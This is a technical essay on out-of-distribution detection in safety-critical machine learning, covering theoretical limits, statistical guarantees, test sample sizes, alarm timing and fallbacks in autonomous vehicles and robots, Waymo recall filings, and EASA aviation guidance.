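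Strict control of false alarms can make detection nearly impossible. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, consider a common procedure that limits the share of alarms that are false. It sorts the $p$ values in a batch of $m$ inputs and flags the $k$ smallest, for the largest $k$ at which the $k$-th value is at most $\alpha k/m$. With 1,000 reserved inputs, a batch of 1,000 and a limit of 10%, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/1001, so the procedure must flag either no inputs or at least ten. A perfect score catches every novelty if the batch contains ten, but only 3.1% of them on average if it contains five. The operator cannot tell from the output whether the procedure meets a detection target, because nobody knows which inputs were novel.

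### What an algorithm can learn without novel examples

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a 2022 paper on whether an algorithm can learn to detect novel inputs from familiar data alone. To count as learning, the algorithm's error must approach the best achievable level as the familiar data grow, for every pair of familiar and novel distributions that might occur. They prove that no algorithm can do this in general if the familiar and novel distributions overlap in some of those pairs.

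Even if familiar and novel inputs never overlap, a detector may not be able to learn to tell them apart. Fang and colleagues prove that detectors built from fully connected networks can learn this for every non-overlapping pair of familiar and novel distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that it offers no practical assurance. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

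Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give a lower bound on worst-case error in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. If a share $q$ of inputs is novel, no algorithm can keep its overall error below $q(1-q)$ for every pair of separate distributions. With 1% novel inputs, that bound is 0.0099, just below the 0.01 error of a detector that never raises an alarm.

Their positive results need a further assumption. The simplest is that every novel input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every possible familiar input. The detector then accepts anything within $\tau$ of a training example and flags the rest. Suppose inputs are single numbers, $\tau$ is 1, and the training examples are 2 and 5. The detector accepts values from 1 to 3 and from 4 to 6. It can't miss a novel input, because no novel input lies that close to a familiar one. If 3.5 is familiar, the detector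 flags it by mistake, but adding a training example within 1 of it would correct that.

This method guarantees detections from the start, and false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs lie in a region of known size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. But that number can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is a serious obstacle for images. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for separate distributions when there are known limits on how abruptly one of the densities changes.

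The weak point is the minimum distance $\tau$, because it is an assumption about novel inputs that nobody has collected. The speed-limit sign with the lorry symbol, for example, may be very close to a familiar sign in the model's features. A smaller $\tau$ would allow for the new sign but would also require more training data to avoid false alarms. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because benchmark data have convenient properties such as this minimum distance. A developer has to show that data from the road also have these properties.

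Detection is easier with several inputs from the same source. *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* (2024) analyses tests on a batch of $m$ inputs. The probability of detecting a new distribution approaches 1 as $m$ grows, provided the distribution is far enough from the familiar one. If the distance shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{m}$, no test is likely to detect it. Roughly, a condition half as far from the familiar data takes four times as many inputs to detect. A car could collect enough images of an unusual haze over a few minutes, but it may have only a second or two to detect an unusual object in its lane.

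### A detection guarantee from a mixed sample

A developer can guarantee a detection rate without labelling any novel inputs. The method in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) requires a clean sample of familiar inputs and an unlabelled sample that also contains novel ones. The developer must also know what share of the mixed sample is novel, or at least an upper limit on that share.

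Suppose that share is 10%. At some threshold, the detector flags 5% of the clean sample and 13% of the mixed one. Familiar inputs make up 90% of the mixed sample, so they account for 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5 percentage points of the 13. The other 8.5 points must come from the novel 10%, so the detector flags 85% of the novel inputs. The developer can then lower the threshold until this estimate reaches the required rate. The guarantee holds even for a poor detector, but it will raise more false alarms.

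The estimate is a difference between two noisy measurements, divided by a small number, so it needs a lot of data. Liu and colleagues prove that each sample must contain more than

$$n = \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac{2-q}{q}\right)^2$$

inputs, where $q$ is the novel share, $\epsilon$ is the allowance for sampling error and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Suppose the developer sets the threshold for an estimated detection rate of 95% and wants to guarantee 90% with 95% confidence. Both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are then 0.05:

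| Share of mixed sample that is novel | Inputs needed in each sample |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 7,900 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 35 million |
| 0.1% | 3.5 billion |

The third row corresponds to the worked safety calculation.

The formula is conservative, and smaller samples often work reasonably well. On artificial data with 10,000 inputs per sample and a target detection rate of 98%, the algorithm detected 93% of novelties on average when they made up 1% of the data, and 97.5% when they made up 10%. On six ordinary data sets, with some categories held out as novelties, false alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. The estimated share of novelties also needs to be accurate, since overestimating it by at most one percentage point raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

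The strongest assumption is that future novelties come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample. This is plausible for the survey of freshwater insects that Liu and colleagues had in mind, because a species that turns up this month and is missing from the training data will probably turn up again next month. A mixed sample of last year's traffic does not support the same assumption about a vehicle that goes on sale next year. Liu and colleagues also say that such a guarantee makes no sense when an adversary chooses the novelties.

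| Method | What the developer must have or know | False alarms guaranteed | Detections guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal test (Bates and colleagues) | Familiar data that match future familiar inputs | Yes | No |
| Known minimum distance (Garov and Chaudhuri) | Familiar data and a true value of $\tau$ | Yes, with enough data | Yes |
| Mixed sample (Liu and colleagues) | Unlabelled data containing the same novelties as the future, and a limit on their share | No | Yes |

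Both methods that guarantee detections start from a fact about the novelties, and familiar data cannot supply it.

### How many novelties a test needs

A developer can also estimate the detection rate directly, by collecting novel inputs and counting how many the detector flags. If the novelties are independent draws from the population the system will meet, the calculation is simple. A detector with miss rate $m$ catches all $n$ of them with probability $(1-m)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below $m$, the developer needs enough novelties to bring this probability down to 0.05:

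| Miss rate to rule out | Novelties needed with no misses | Novelties needed with one miss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

In the worked example, 29 novelties would support the detection rate of 0.90 if the detector caught them all. To have a good chance of doing that, the detector's true rate would have to be considerably higher than 0.90. A detector that catches 95% of novelties would catch all 29 only 23% of the time, and one that catches 99% would do so 75% of the time.

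The harder condition is independence. A detector that misses one photograph of a fallen ladder will probably miss most other photographs of the same ladder, so a thousand of them do not amount to a thousand independent tests. In the extreme case, the detector either catches or misses every image of a given kind, so only the number of kinds counts. With five kinds and no misses, as with SMIRK's five shapes, the developer can claim only that the miss rate is below about 45%, however many images show each kind.

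Real tests fall between these extremes. A standard correction from survey sampling divides the number of images by $1 + (b-1)\rho$, where $b$ is the number of images per kind and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a kind. For a test with 200 images of each of five kinds, the 1,000 images are equivalent to about ten independent images if $\rho$ is 0.5, and about 48 if $\rho$ is 0.1. The correction is unreliable here because five kinds are too few to estimate $\rho$ well.

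If a detector caught all 5,879 images in NINCO, treating each image as a separate test would put its miss rate below 0.05%, but treating each of the 64 classes as a single test would put it only below 4.6%. Counting classes is safer because miss rates varied widely between them. Even then, the result applies only to unfamiliar inputs like those in NINCO.

### Where the test novelties can come from

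The easiest approach is to hold out whole categories that the developer already has. For example, the developer trains the model and detector without cyclists, then counts how many cyclists the detector flags. Liu and colleagues did this with Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. They trained a classifier on 200 classes and used the other 800 as novel inputs. If the developer repeated the test with at least 29 held-out categories and the detector caught all of them, that would be enough categories to support a claim of a 90% detection rate.

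Somebody had already thought of, collected and named every held-out category, so inputs that nobody listed may be stranger or subtler than a category chosen at random from the list. A model trained without one category, such as cyclists, also differs from the model in the car. Holding out 29 categories in turn therefore tests 29 slightly different detectors, and the result describes the developer's method better than it describes the product.

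An independent team can reduce the developer's influence on the test. After the developer freezes the model, the detector and the threshold, the team collects novelties without revealing them in advance, so the developer cannot tune the detector to the test, as often happens with public benchmarks. But the test is limited to novelties the team can imagine. Team members have probably read the same accident reports as the developer, and they may prefer dramatic objects such as sofas and escaped horses to a slightly unusual road marking. They also have to guess how often each kind of novelty occurs. Each novelty can be used only once, because after the developer has seen and corrected a miss, that novelty is a known hazard.

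How the team prepares its images can also decide the result. Bomatter and colleagues cite a detector that had to separate photographs of faces from a collection of smaller pictures. Its AUROC was 0.999 when researchers enlarged the smaller pictures to match the faces, but 0.502, no better than guessing, when they shrank the faces instead. The detector had responded to the blur from enlargement. A team testing a car should therefore record both its novelties and familiar scenes through the car's own camera and image processing.

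Novel inputs first encountered in operation are the most relevant evidence, because they come from the population the system faces. The developer has to record each one, along with the score the deployed detector gave it, before retraining. Once an input is in the training data, the retrained detector's score for it no longer shows how that detector would have responded to a first encounter. The retrained detector is also a different product, so the developer has to justify applying the old results to it.

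This evidence accumulates slowly and covers only past inputs. Its quality also depends on how engineers find the novel ones. If they find them through crashes, the sample contains mostly inputs that the model got wrong. If they find them through the detector's own alarms, the measured detection rate is 100% by construction.

### What alarm logs leave out

Many systems store an input only when it triggers an alarm. Suppose a fleet meets 60 scenes with drifting smoke and 40 with a new kind of temporary sign, and the detector flags all of the smoke and none of the signs. The log contains 60 genuine novelties and no record of the 40 missed signs, so the detector appears successful. Engineers add the smoke scenes to the training data but remain unaware of the signs. A fall in the number of alarms would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the road has become more ordinary or that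 the novelties have become harder to detect.

To find the novel inputs a detector misses, engineers need a source of novel inputs that doesn't depend on the detector, such as safety drivers who report anything strange. If the drivers report 50 novel inputs and the detector flagged 35 of them, its estimated detection rate is 70%. This estimate assumes that the inputs drivers report are no easier for the detector to flag than the ones they overlook. That is doubtful, because conspicuous inputs are easier for both people and detectors to spot.

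Engineers can also inspect a random sample of the inputs that the detector accepted. In the worked example, about one accepted input in a thousand is a missed novelty. To show with 95% confidence that the share is below one in a thousand, reviewers would have to check 2,995 independent accepted inputs and find no missed novelties. This audit measures the product $q(1-d)$, which is the quantity in the safety bound, so engineers don't need to estimate $q$ and $d$ separately.

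Reviewing three thousand images is feasible, but the target in that example was lenient, and one a thousand times stricter would need about three million. Consecutive frames don't count as independent samples, and the reviewers have to recognise missed novelties. Checking only inputs that scored just below the threshold would take less work, but it would overlook the most worrying misses, the novelties that the detector scored as completely ordinary.

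A detector that learns from its own alarms can come to raise more false ones. Some recent detectors store the most unusual inputs they receive in a dictionary of novelties and compare later inputs with it. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) examines the case where novelties are rare and arrive in bursts, as they usually do in service. Most batches then contain only familiar inputs, so the detector stores the least typical of these as novelties and then treats similar inputs as novel. With some scoring methods, the problem appears suddenly when the share of novelties crosses a critical value, and it persists when the share returns to its earlier level. The paper proposes admitting an input to the dictionary only on statistical evidence that earlier admissions cannot influence. This limits the expected share of familiar inputs among those admitted but, like the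 conformal test, doesn't guarantee a detection rate.

### Updating estimates in service

Instead of relying on one test before release, a developer can keep revising an estimate as the system operates. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose doing this separately for each situation. They divide the operational design domain into combinations of conditions, such as rain at night, and count the model's successes and failures in each. With $r$ successes and $s$ failures, the estimated success rate and its uncertainty are

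$$E = \frac{r + 2a}{r + s + 2}, \qquad U = \frac{2}{r + s + 2}$$

where $a$ is the rate that engineers assume before they have any data, 0.5 by default. If the system is unsure which situation it is in, it divides the observation. A failure when rain is 80% likely adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy situation and 0.2 to the dry one.

Herd and colleagues applied this to YOLOv12, an object detector, on labelled driving images. The table shows how often it found people:

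| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure hides the poor result in fog, and the uncertainty reflects that result's small sample of 22 people. Separate results for each condition are much better than one average because an engineer who sees the fog result could collect more foggy images or keep the system out of fog until they are available. These are success rates for an object detector, but a developer could keep the same kind of record for a novelty detector by counting flagged and missed novelties instead of found and missed people.

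For either record, someone must establish what the system missed. The experiment used images in which people had already labelled every pedestrian. In service, another sensor, a driver or a later review would have to identify the misses, because a log of alarms would contain only the successes. Herd and colleagues also warn that their method never discounts old observations, so the estimate can become overconfident if performance changes.

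For situations the system has rarely encountered, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. The test images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the model missed it. The formula gives a success rate of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67. For a defined situation with no observations, it gives the assumed rate of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 1, which correctly indicates that no data supports the 0.5.

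Herd and colleagues state that their overall estimate is "blind" to scenarios that nobody has encountered or conceived, and that every scenario-based method shares this limitation. The system would probably classify a new condition as one of the defined ones. Smoke might count as fog, and a few easy encounters with smoke could then make the result for fog look better than it is. The categories can also hide failures that cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night. Finer categories would help, but their number multiplies with every condition added, and most would have hardly any data.

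Operating data can indicate how much remains unseen. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds observed exactly once by the total number of observations, which approximates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. Suppose an audit that doesn't rely on alarms finds 400 novel encounters, and 60 of them are the only example of their kind. If encounters are independent and the mix of novelties stays stable, about 15% of future novel encounters would be of a kind not yet on record. The estimate does not show what those novelties will be or whether the detector will flag them. If the developer counts none of them as detected, the overall detection rate can be at most 0.85, even if the detector catches every kind already on record. That is below the 0.90 needed in the worked example.

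## Checking that an alarm leads to a safe outcome

A high detection rate doesn't prevent accidents by itself. The bound in the worked calculation counted every flagged failure as safe, so the developer also has to show that the fallback is the right one and takes effect in time.

### From the first alarm to a stopped car

Suppose a car is travelling at 70 km/h on a dry road when an unfamiliar object comes into view. The car's camera takes ten images a second. The detector scores the next image and flags it, and a filter confirms the alarm after two more flagged images. The software then decides to brake, and the brakes take effect. The scoring time below is close to the longest processing time that Borg and colleagues measured in SMIRK. The other figures are invented but plausible.

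| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waiting for the next image | 0.10 s | 1.9 m |
| Scoring the image | 0.05 s | 1.0 m |
| Confirming the alarm on two more images | 0.20 s | 3.9 m |
| Choosing a response | 0.05 s | 1.0 m |
| Building up brake pressure | 0.30 s | 5.8 m |
| Braking to a stop at 7 m/s² | 2.78 s | 27.0 m |
| Total | 3.48 s | 40.6 m |

If the object is 40 metres away at the start, the car hits it at about 10 km/h. Without the two confirming images, the car would stop three metres before the object. With five confirming images, it would hit the object at about 34 km/h. Short delays matter this much because a car that brakes steadily still has half its speed after three quarters of its braking distance.

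The developer therefore needs to know how far away the detector can flag an object, as well as how often. If it doesn't flag an object until the car is 30 metres away, this car can't stop in time even if it brakes at the first alarm. On a wet road, where the car might slow at only 4 m/s², braking alone would take 47 metres.

### How confirmation affects false alarms and misses

At ten images a second, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. The developer can make the system respond only after several flagged images in a row, rather than raising the threshold, which would cause more misses.

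How much this helps depends on whether false alarms cluster. Let $r$ be the probability that a false alarm on one image is followed by another on the next. The number of separate false alarms per hour that last for at least $k$ images is then

$$N_k = 36{,}000 \times 0.05 \times (1-r)\,r^{k-1}$$

An hour of driving produces 36,000 images, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them. The factor $1-r$ counts each unbroken run of flagged images once, and $r^{k-1}$ is the share of runs that reach $k$ images. If images were independent, $r$ would be 0.05. The table compares this with an invented value of 0.9:

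| Flagged images required in a row | False alarms per hour, independent images | False alarms per hour, $r$ = 0.9 | Added distance at 70 km/h |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,710 | 180 | 0 m |
| 2 | 86 | 162 | 1.9 m |
| 3 | 4.3 | 146 | 3.9 m |
| 5 | 0.01 | 118 | 7.8 m |
| 10 | practically 0 | 70 | 17.5 m |

With independent images, requiring three in a row nearly solves the problem. With clustered false alarms, it removes fewer than a fifth of them.

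Real images are closer to the clustered case. The car moves only about two metres between images, so an odd shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger several. Yuhas and Easwaran assume independence over time in their risk calculation but concede that this is unrealistic, because the conditions that make an input unfamiliar rarely change much from one image to the next. A developer can instead count separate false alarms directly in long recordings of ordinary driving.

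Requiring three flagged images in a row before responding can also cause misses. Suppose the detector flags a novel object in 80% of images, independently. The chance that it has met this requirement is 51% after three images, 82% after six and 96% after ten, when the car has travelled nearly 20 metres. Requiring any two of three images instead raises the chance after three images to 90%, but ordinary images trigger this looser rule 58 times as often. If the detector misses the object for the same reason in every image, waiting for more images doesn't help, and the car keeps moving in the meantime.

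Kaakai and Raffi (2023) argue in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* that a single wrong output rarely causes an accident in a well-designed system, because engineers have removed single points of failure. They worry more about failures that persist. Their proposed monitor has three parts. The first checks the present input or output, the second searches a short window of recent data for patterns such as an oscillating output, and the third extrapolates trends to raise an alarm before a limit is crossed. The third part might recover some of the time spent on confirmation.

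At publication, they had results only for the part that checks the present, which monitors image brightness and blur for a model that inspects welds at the carmaker Renault. In an independent test on 11,000 images, this monitor caught 90% to 100% of images with medium or strong degradation, depending on the type, but 21% to 32% of its alarms were false.

### Sharing a processor between the detector and the braking model

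A car's computer may not be able to score an image in 50 milliseconds while it also runs the braking model. Yuhas and Easwaran ran both on one small processor, an Nvidia Jetson Nano, where the two networks had to take turns. If either missed its deadline, the system discarded its work and took no action on it.

The test images came from a driving simulator, with rain added at levels from 0% to 90%. The braking model, a small version of the object detector YOLOv7, had trained on images with at most 10% rain, and anything rainier counted as out-of-distribution. The system brakes if YOLOv7 finds a vehicle or pedestrian or if the out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm. SMIRK's detector, by contrast, can only cancel braking.

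Larger images make each network more accurate but slower. The team searched for the combination of image sizes, detector type and thresholds with the lowest risk, which they defined as

$$R = 3\,P(\text{no braking when needed}) + P(\text{needless braking})$$

The weights reflect their judgement that a head-on collision is three times as severe as being hit from behind.

| Design | Images per second | Image size for YOLOv7 | Image size for detector | Processor use | Risk |
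|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| YOLOv7 alone | 4 | 192 × 192 | none | 93% | 0.634 |
| With detector | 3 | 384 × 384 | 16 × 16 | 66% | 0.274 |
| With detector | 4 | 160 × 160 | 64 × 64 | 92% | 0.210 |
| With detector | 5 | no workable design | no workable design | – | – |

At four images a second, adding the detector reduced the risk by two thirds, from 0.634 to 0.210, even though YOLOv7 had to work with smaller images. The paper's headline figure of 42.3% is the absolute difference. Detectors that rebuild the whole image often missed their deadlines, so they did worse in every experiment than detectors that used only the compressed representation.

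The hardware also limits the car's speed. At four images per second, a car moving at 70 km/h covers 4.9 metres between images, so it would travel almost ten metres while the system confirmed an alarm on two more images.

Most of the remaining risk came from needless braking. Needless braking has a weight of 1, so the best design must have braked needlessly on more than a tenth of the test images. Rain probably caused some of this, because a correct rain alarm on an empty road counts as needless braking. Drivers would not accept a car that braked hard whenever it rained, so a rain alarm should make the car drive more slowly until the rain stops.

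The experiment is good evidence that developers should design the two networks together. It is weaker evidence about unknown hazards, because the team tuned the better detector to the internal variable that responded most to rain and chose thresholds using rainy images. The team also warns that its risk figures are invalid if the data don't include the unusual cases the system will meet in operation.

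### Harmless and dangerous novelties in a robot task

A system may also respond needlessly to something that really is new but harmless. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens with a simulated robot arm. The arm had learned to pick up a box and move it to a target through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. The team then changed the task in five ways and ran 100 attempts with each change. They counted an attempt as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from a height of more than 10 cm.

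The fallback in this experiment is to freeze the arm. For each dangerous attempt, they replayed the same starting conditions and froze the arm at earlier and earlier steps until doing so prevented the fall.

| Change | Successful attempts | Dangerous attempts | Preventable by freezing | Average warning needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 99 | 0 | – | – |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 12.6 steps |
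| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 | 18.9 steps |
| Sphere instead of box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 16.3 steps |
| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 9.9 steps |
| Box moving by itself | 44 | 68 | 27 | 20.2 steps |

Of the 500 changed attempts, 302 involved no dangerous fall. The other 198 did, but freezing the arm could not have prevented 47 of those falls. A detector that flagged every changed attempt and no ordinary one would get a perfect benchmark score, even though 349 of its 500 alarms (70%) could not have prevented a dangerous fall.

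The team compared three detectors. The first measures the distance from the current state to the nearest states in the training data. The second, an LSTM (a network with a memory of earlier steps), predicts the next few states and measures the prediction error. The third, PEDM, predicts the next state from the current state and the arm's action, so it can detect objects that respond unexpectedly to the arm.

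They first scored the detectors by AUROC, counting every step of a changed attempt as out-of-distribution. They then set thresholds that accepted 99% of ordinary steps and counted an alarm as a detection only if it came early enough for freezing the arm to prevent the fall. An alarm counted as false if the attempt had no fall to prevent.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Timely detections | False alarm rate |
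|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.90 | 52% | 85% |
| LSTM | 0.89 | 55% | 84% |
| PEDM | 0.90 | 65% | 81% |

The AUROCs are almost identical and do not show how often the detectors fail to raise the alarm in time. With the sphere, all three detectors had an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98, but the share of timely detections was 58% for nearest neighbours, 69% for the LSTM and 81% for PEDM. The first two often raised the alarm only after the sphere had fallen.

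The heavy box was the hardest to detect in time, with rates from 10% to 43%. The detectors received only positions and movements, so the box seemed normal until the arm tried to lift it. For the box near the table's edge, which is unusual from the first step, the nearest-neighbour detector did best, catching 92% of the preventable falls in time.

Some of the false alarms result from the scoring, because a single flagged step counts against the whole attempt. If each step independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, an ordinary attempt of 50 steps would have a 39% chance of at least one. Confirming an alarm over several steps would reduce this chance but use up part of the 10 to 20 steps of warning that the fallback needs.

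Haider and colleagues conclude that detecting a novelty doesn't show whether it is a threat. Their rates apply to one simulated task with a very simple fallback, and a fallback that lowered the box gently might prevent more falls. But a safety assessor can ask for the same measurement on any system, in which an alarm counts as a detection only if the fallback would still have worked.

### When stopping is itself hazardous

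Freezing the arm could prevent only 27 of the 68 falls with the moving box, presumably because the box kept moving after the arm stopped. Stopping a car has the same weakness when the hazard is another vehicle. A car that stops in a fast lane, on a railway crossing or beside a spreading fire may be in more danger than one that keeps going.

Hard braking is also risky for the traffic behind. A driver who follows one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit the car in front if both cars brake equally hard.

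The fallback will operate mostly in ordinary traffic. If one image in a thousand is novel, and the detector flags 90% of novel images and 5% of the rest, fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine. The developer therefore has to show that the fallback is safe after false alarms as well as genuine ones.

Slowing down is a gentler response that works well for lasting conditions such as haze. At 50 km/h, the car in the time budget would need 23.5 metres to stop instead of 40.6, a far larger gain than skipping the confirming images would give. But slowing down is a poor response to a sofa in the lane 40 metres ahead. Haze and the sofa might get the same unfamiliarity score, so the system needs other information to choose between slowing down and braking hard.

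A large language model that can interpret images might supply that information by describing the scene and choosing a response. But a car at 70 km/h travels 19 metres for every second the model takes, so the car would have to start slowing before the model responds. The developer would also need evidence that the model chooses well in scenes nobody has collected, which is the same difficulty as before.

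### Handing over to a person

After an alarm, many systems rely on a person in the vehicle or at a remote desk to take over. A driver who takes two seconds to react adds 39 metres to the stopping distance, almost doubling it. A handover is therefore suitable only if the vehicle can remain safe while it waits for the person to respond.

Keeping a human's attention is a problem even in weld inspection, where the weld can wait indefinitely. Kaakai and Raffi report that Renault's inspectors used to check every weld on a screen, and that their attention was likely to decline because nearly all the welds were good. A driver supervising a car that almost never needs help is in a similar position.

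Frequent alarms can also overload remote operators. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to deal with each alarm. With the three-image rule and independent images, a car would raise 4.3 false alarms an hour, so one operator could handle at most about 28 cars. With the clustered false alarms from the earlier table, a single car would raise 146 an hour, which is too many for one operator. A remote operator may also depend on the same dirty camera that caused the alarm, and the connection can fail, so the vehicle still needs an automatic fallback.

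### What Waymo's recalls establish

After an incident, it can be hard to tell whether a car failed to recognise a hazard or recognised it and responded wrongly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 17 June, covers 3,871 robotaxis and lists 13 events in which cars entered freeway construction zones.

Six of the events took place in Phoenix in April. According to the filing, the cars did not recognise the ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones.

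The other seven took place in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes these events to the cars wrongly prioritising avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. It is therefore unclear from the filing whether these cars recognised the zone.

The filing also doesn't mention an out-of-distribution detector, so it doesn't show that one missed the construction zones, or that one raised an alarm and the car responded badly. Cones and closure signs are common, so the scenes may have looked familiar.

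The remedy covers both explanations, so it doesn't settle the question either. In the amended filing of 2 July, Waymo describes software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. The company also expanded remote assistance, but this helps only after a car has entered a construction zone by mistake. Preventing entry still depends on the software and on advance information about closures.

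Waymo's earlier *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives a clearer example, in which an empty robotaxi came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. Better detection would not have helped, because the car responded inadequately to a hazard it had already detected.

A correct response can also end too soon. In a filing about school buses, Waymo (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but moved off before the lights were off or the arm was retracted. Waymo updated the software, but *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the violations under federal investigation happened after that update. A test of the fallback therefore has to continue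 after the car stops, until the hazard has passed.

Freeway incidents continued after the remedy for construction zones. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and 11 more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California then barred the company's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and issued a new recall of 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

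At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways. Its interim remedy for floods similarly used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads with a higher risk of flooding. Both measures narrow the operational design domain, so they can work even if the car fails to recognise the hazard or responds to it wrongly.

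## Deciding what the detector may be claimed to show

Narrowing the operational design domain, as Waymo did, leaves fewer hazards for a detector to catch. A developer can also claim less for the detector. Even without a detection rate for unknown hazards, a developer may still have good evidence that the detector finds gaps in the training data, or that it keeps a drone's vision system from operating at too high an altitude. How much a safety case may rely on such evidence depends partly on the regulator.

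### What aviation guidance allows

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper lists objectives for companies seeking approval of a machine-learning system and suggests ways to meet them. Companies can use this guidance until formal rules exist, though the agency does not call it definitive.

The agency uses "operational domain" for the operating conditions of the whole system and "ODD" for those of the machine-learning component. In the drone tests by Torens and colleagues, the aircraft could fly at up to 100 metres, but the network used to detect people was meant to work only between 20 and 50 metres. At 80 metres, the drone was within its operational domain but outside the network's ODD, so it had to stay safe without relying on the network.

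EASA expects companies to monitor for inputs outside these conditions and to keep the operation safe when they occur. It notes that monitoring can be fairly simple for a few sensor readings but much harder for images or language, where an out-of-distribution detector "could be envisaged". Torens and colleagues quote firmer wording from elsewhere in the concept paper, under which the requirements for a machine-learning component should include detecting out-of-distribution data, and the system should be able to check that its inputs stay within both the range and the distribution for which its performance is guaranteed.

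None of this allows developers to leave part of the ODD uncovered. EASA classes inadequate coverage of the ODD in the training data as epistemic uncertainty, meaning a lack of knowledge. Developers have to address it through learning assurance rather than by relying on a monitor. Learning assurance concerns how they manage data and how they train and verify the model.

EASA allows a partial exception when a company cannot fully meet every objective for learning assurance and explainability. The company can then reduce the remaining risk by, for example, monitoring the model's output and switching to a traditional backup system. This can compensate for objectives that the company has partly met, but not for gaps in the safety assessment. The safety assessment must also cover the monitor and backup, and may require them to be independent of the model. That independence would be difficult to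 show for a detector that uses the model's own features.

In European aviation, detection can offset some missing coverage but cannot replace coverage altogether. For now, EASA also will not accept machine learning in airborne items at the two highest levels of criticality.

ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard practice for aircraft, comes closer to replacement. Torens and colleagues describe it as an alternative certification strategy for a complex function that engineers cannot prove safe before use. A monitor checks the function's outputs against limits set in advance, and a recovery function takes over if they exceed those limits. In one taxiing system, the monitor looks for large deviations from the runway centreline.

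Runtime checking replaces some design-time assurance in this architecture, but the monitor measures where the aircraft is going. A familiar-looking image is not evidence of the aircraft's path. Torens and colleagues found little discussion of using this architecture to check inputs. They add that the standard practice leaves the switching thresholds to the user and lacks guidance on fitting the architecture into the usual certification process.

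Newer European proposals would still require both coverage and monitoring. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The agency explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that companies would have to ensure that training and test data accurately represent the operating conditions, and would also have to monitor the system in service. Certified systems could not learn during operation, which would presumably exclude a detector that updates itself from its own alarms.

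EASA (2026) then released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June, covering more advanced automation in which the human user may be absent. A fallback that hands control to a pilot would not work when no pilot is present. EASA (2026) still described the third issue as a proposal in September.

These documents apply to aviation, so a car developer can't cite them as permission. Developers working under ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles or UL 4600 on autonomous products have to settle the question from the wording of those standards. Following a recognised method doesn't settle it. Borg and colleagues organised SMIRK's safety case with AMLAS, but the evidence about its detector still came from five shapes in a simulator.

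### Mistaking "in-distribution" for "safe"

Some researchers use the accuracy or recall of a system's detector to judge how safely the system will operate. Hodge and colleagues object that this confuses "in-distribution" with "safe" and "out-of-distribution" with "unsafe". As the robot-arm tests showed, unfamiliar situations are often harmless, and a change in the data may even be beneficial. But the safety case assumed a particular domain, so it cannot guarantee safety outside that domain. Engineers can therefore conclude from an alarm only that they lack evidence about an input.

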